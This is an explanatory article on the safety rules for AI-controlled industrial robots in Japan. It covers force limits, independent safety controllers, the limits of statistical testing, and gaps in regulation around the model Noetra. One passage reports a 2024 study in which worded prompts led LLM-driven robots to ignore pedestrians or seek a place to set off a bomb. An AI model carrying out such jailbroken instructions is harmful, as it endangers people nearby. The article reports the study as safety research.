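Japanese rules long required employers to fence off industrial robots with motors above 80 watts. Since 2013 they have been allowed to leave out the fence if a risk assessment shows the robot is safe, or if the robot meets international standards. The main standard, ISO 10218, received a major revision in 2025. Its limits on contact between robots and people vary by body part. A robot may press on a trapped hand with up to 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms, but the limit for the face is less than half that.

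Manufacturers usually meet such limits with a separate safety controller. It measures speed and force and stops the arm when either is too high, whatever commands the AI model has sent. The controller is simple enough for engineers to analyse in detail, which they can't yet do with a model of several billion parameters.

Testing alone could hardly replace that analysis. Safety functions on industrial robots commonly have to fail dangerously less than once in a million hours. If a system runs for n hours without a dangerous failure, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n per hour. To show that a learned model met the standard, they would need

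n = 3 ÷ 0.000001 = 3 million hours

without a single dangerous failure. A hundred robots working day and night would take almost three and a half years, and the engineers would have to start again if they changed the model.

A safety controller also can't prevent every accident. It can limit how hard the arm pushes, but it doesn't detect that the bracket in the gripper has a sharp edge or that a liquid the robot is about to pour is hot. Stopping the motors makes a fixed arm safe but may cause a two-legged robot to fall on someone. An international standard for robots that have to keep their balance was still being developed in 2025.

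If a robot follows spoken or written instructions, people can also use those instructions to make it do harm. In 2024, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested specially worded prompts on three robot systems controlled by language models, including a four-legged robot and a self-driving simulator. All three carried out harmful actions, such as ignoring pedestrians or looking for a place to set off a bomb. Engineers would have to test for this separately, since a robot can carry out a harmful instruction without exceeding any force limit.

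Noetra's development plan includes safety features, according to GENIAC, but no details are public. NEDO's technical targets contain no safety measure, although the committee could add one in the yearly revision. In its robotics strategy, the government is only considering a certification scheme for safety, privacy and security, and it does not settle who would be liable for an accident. If a robot injured a worker, the factory, the robot maker, the company that adapted the model and Noetra could blame one another.

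Until those rules exist, each factory will have to make its own case that its robot is safe. It will also have to repeat some safety tests whenever it installs a new version of Noetra's model, because new weights can change how a robot moves in ways nobody intended.
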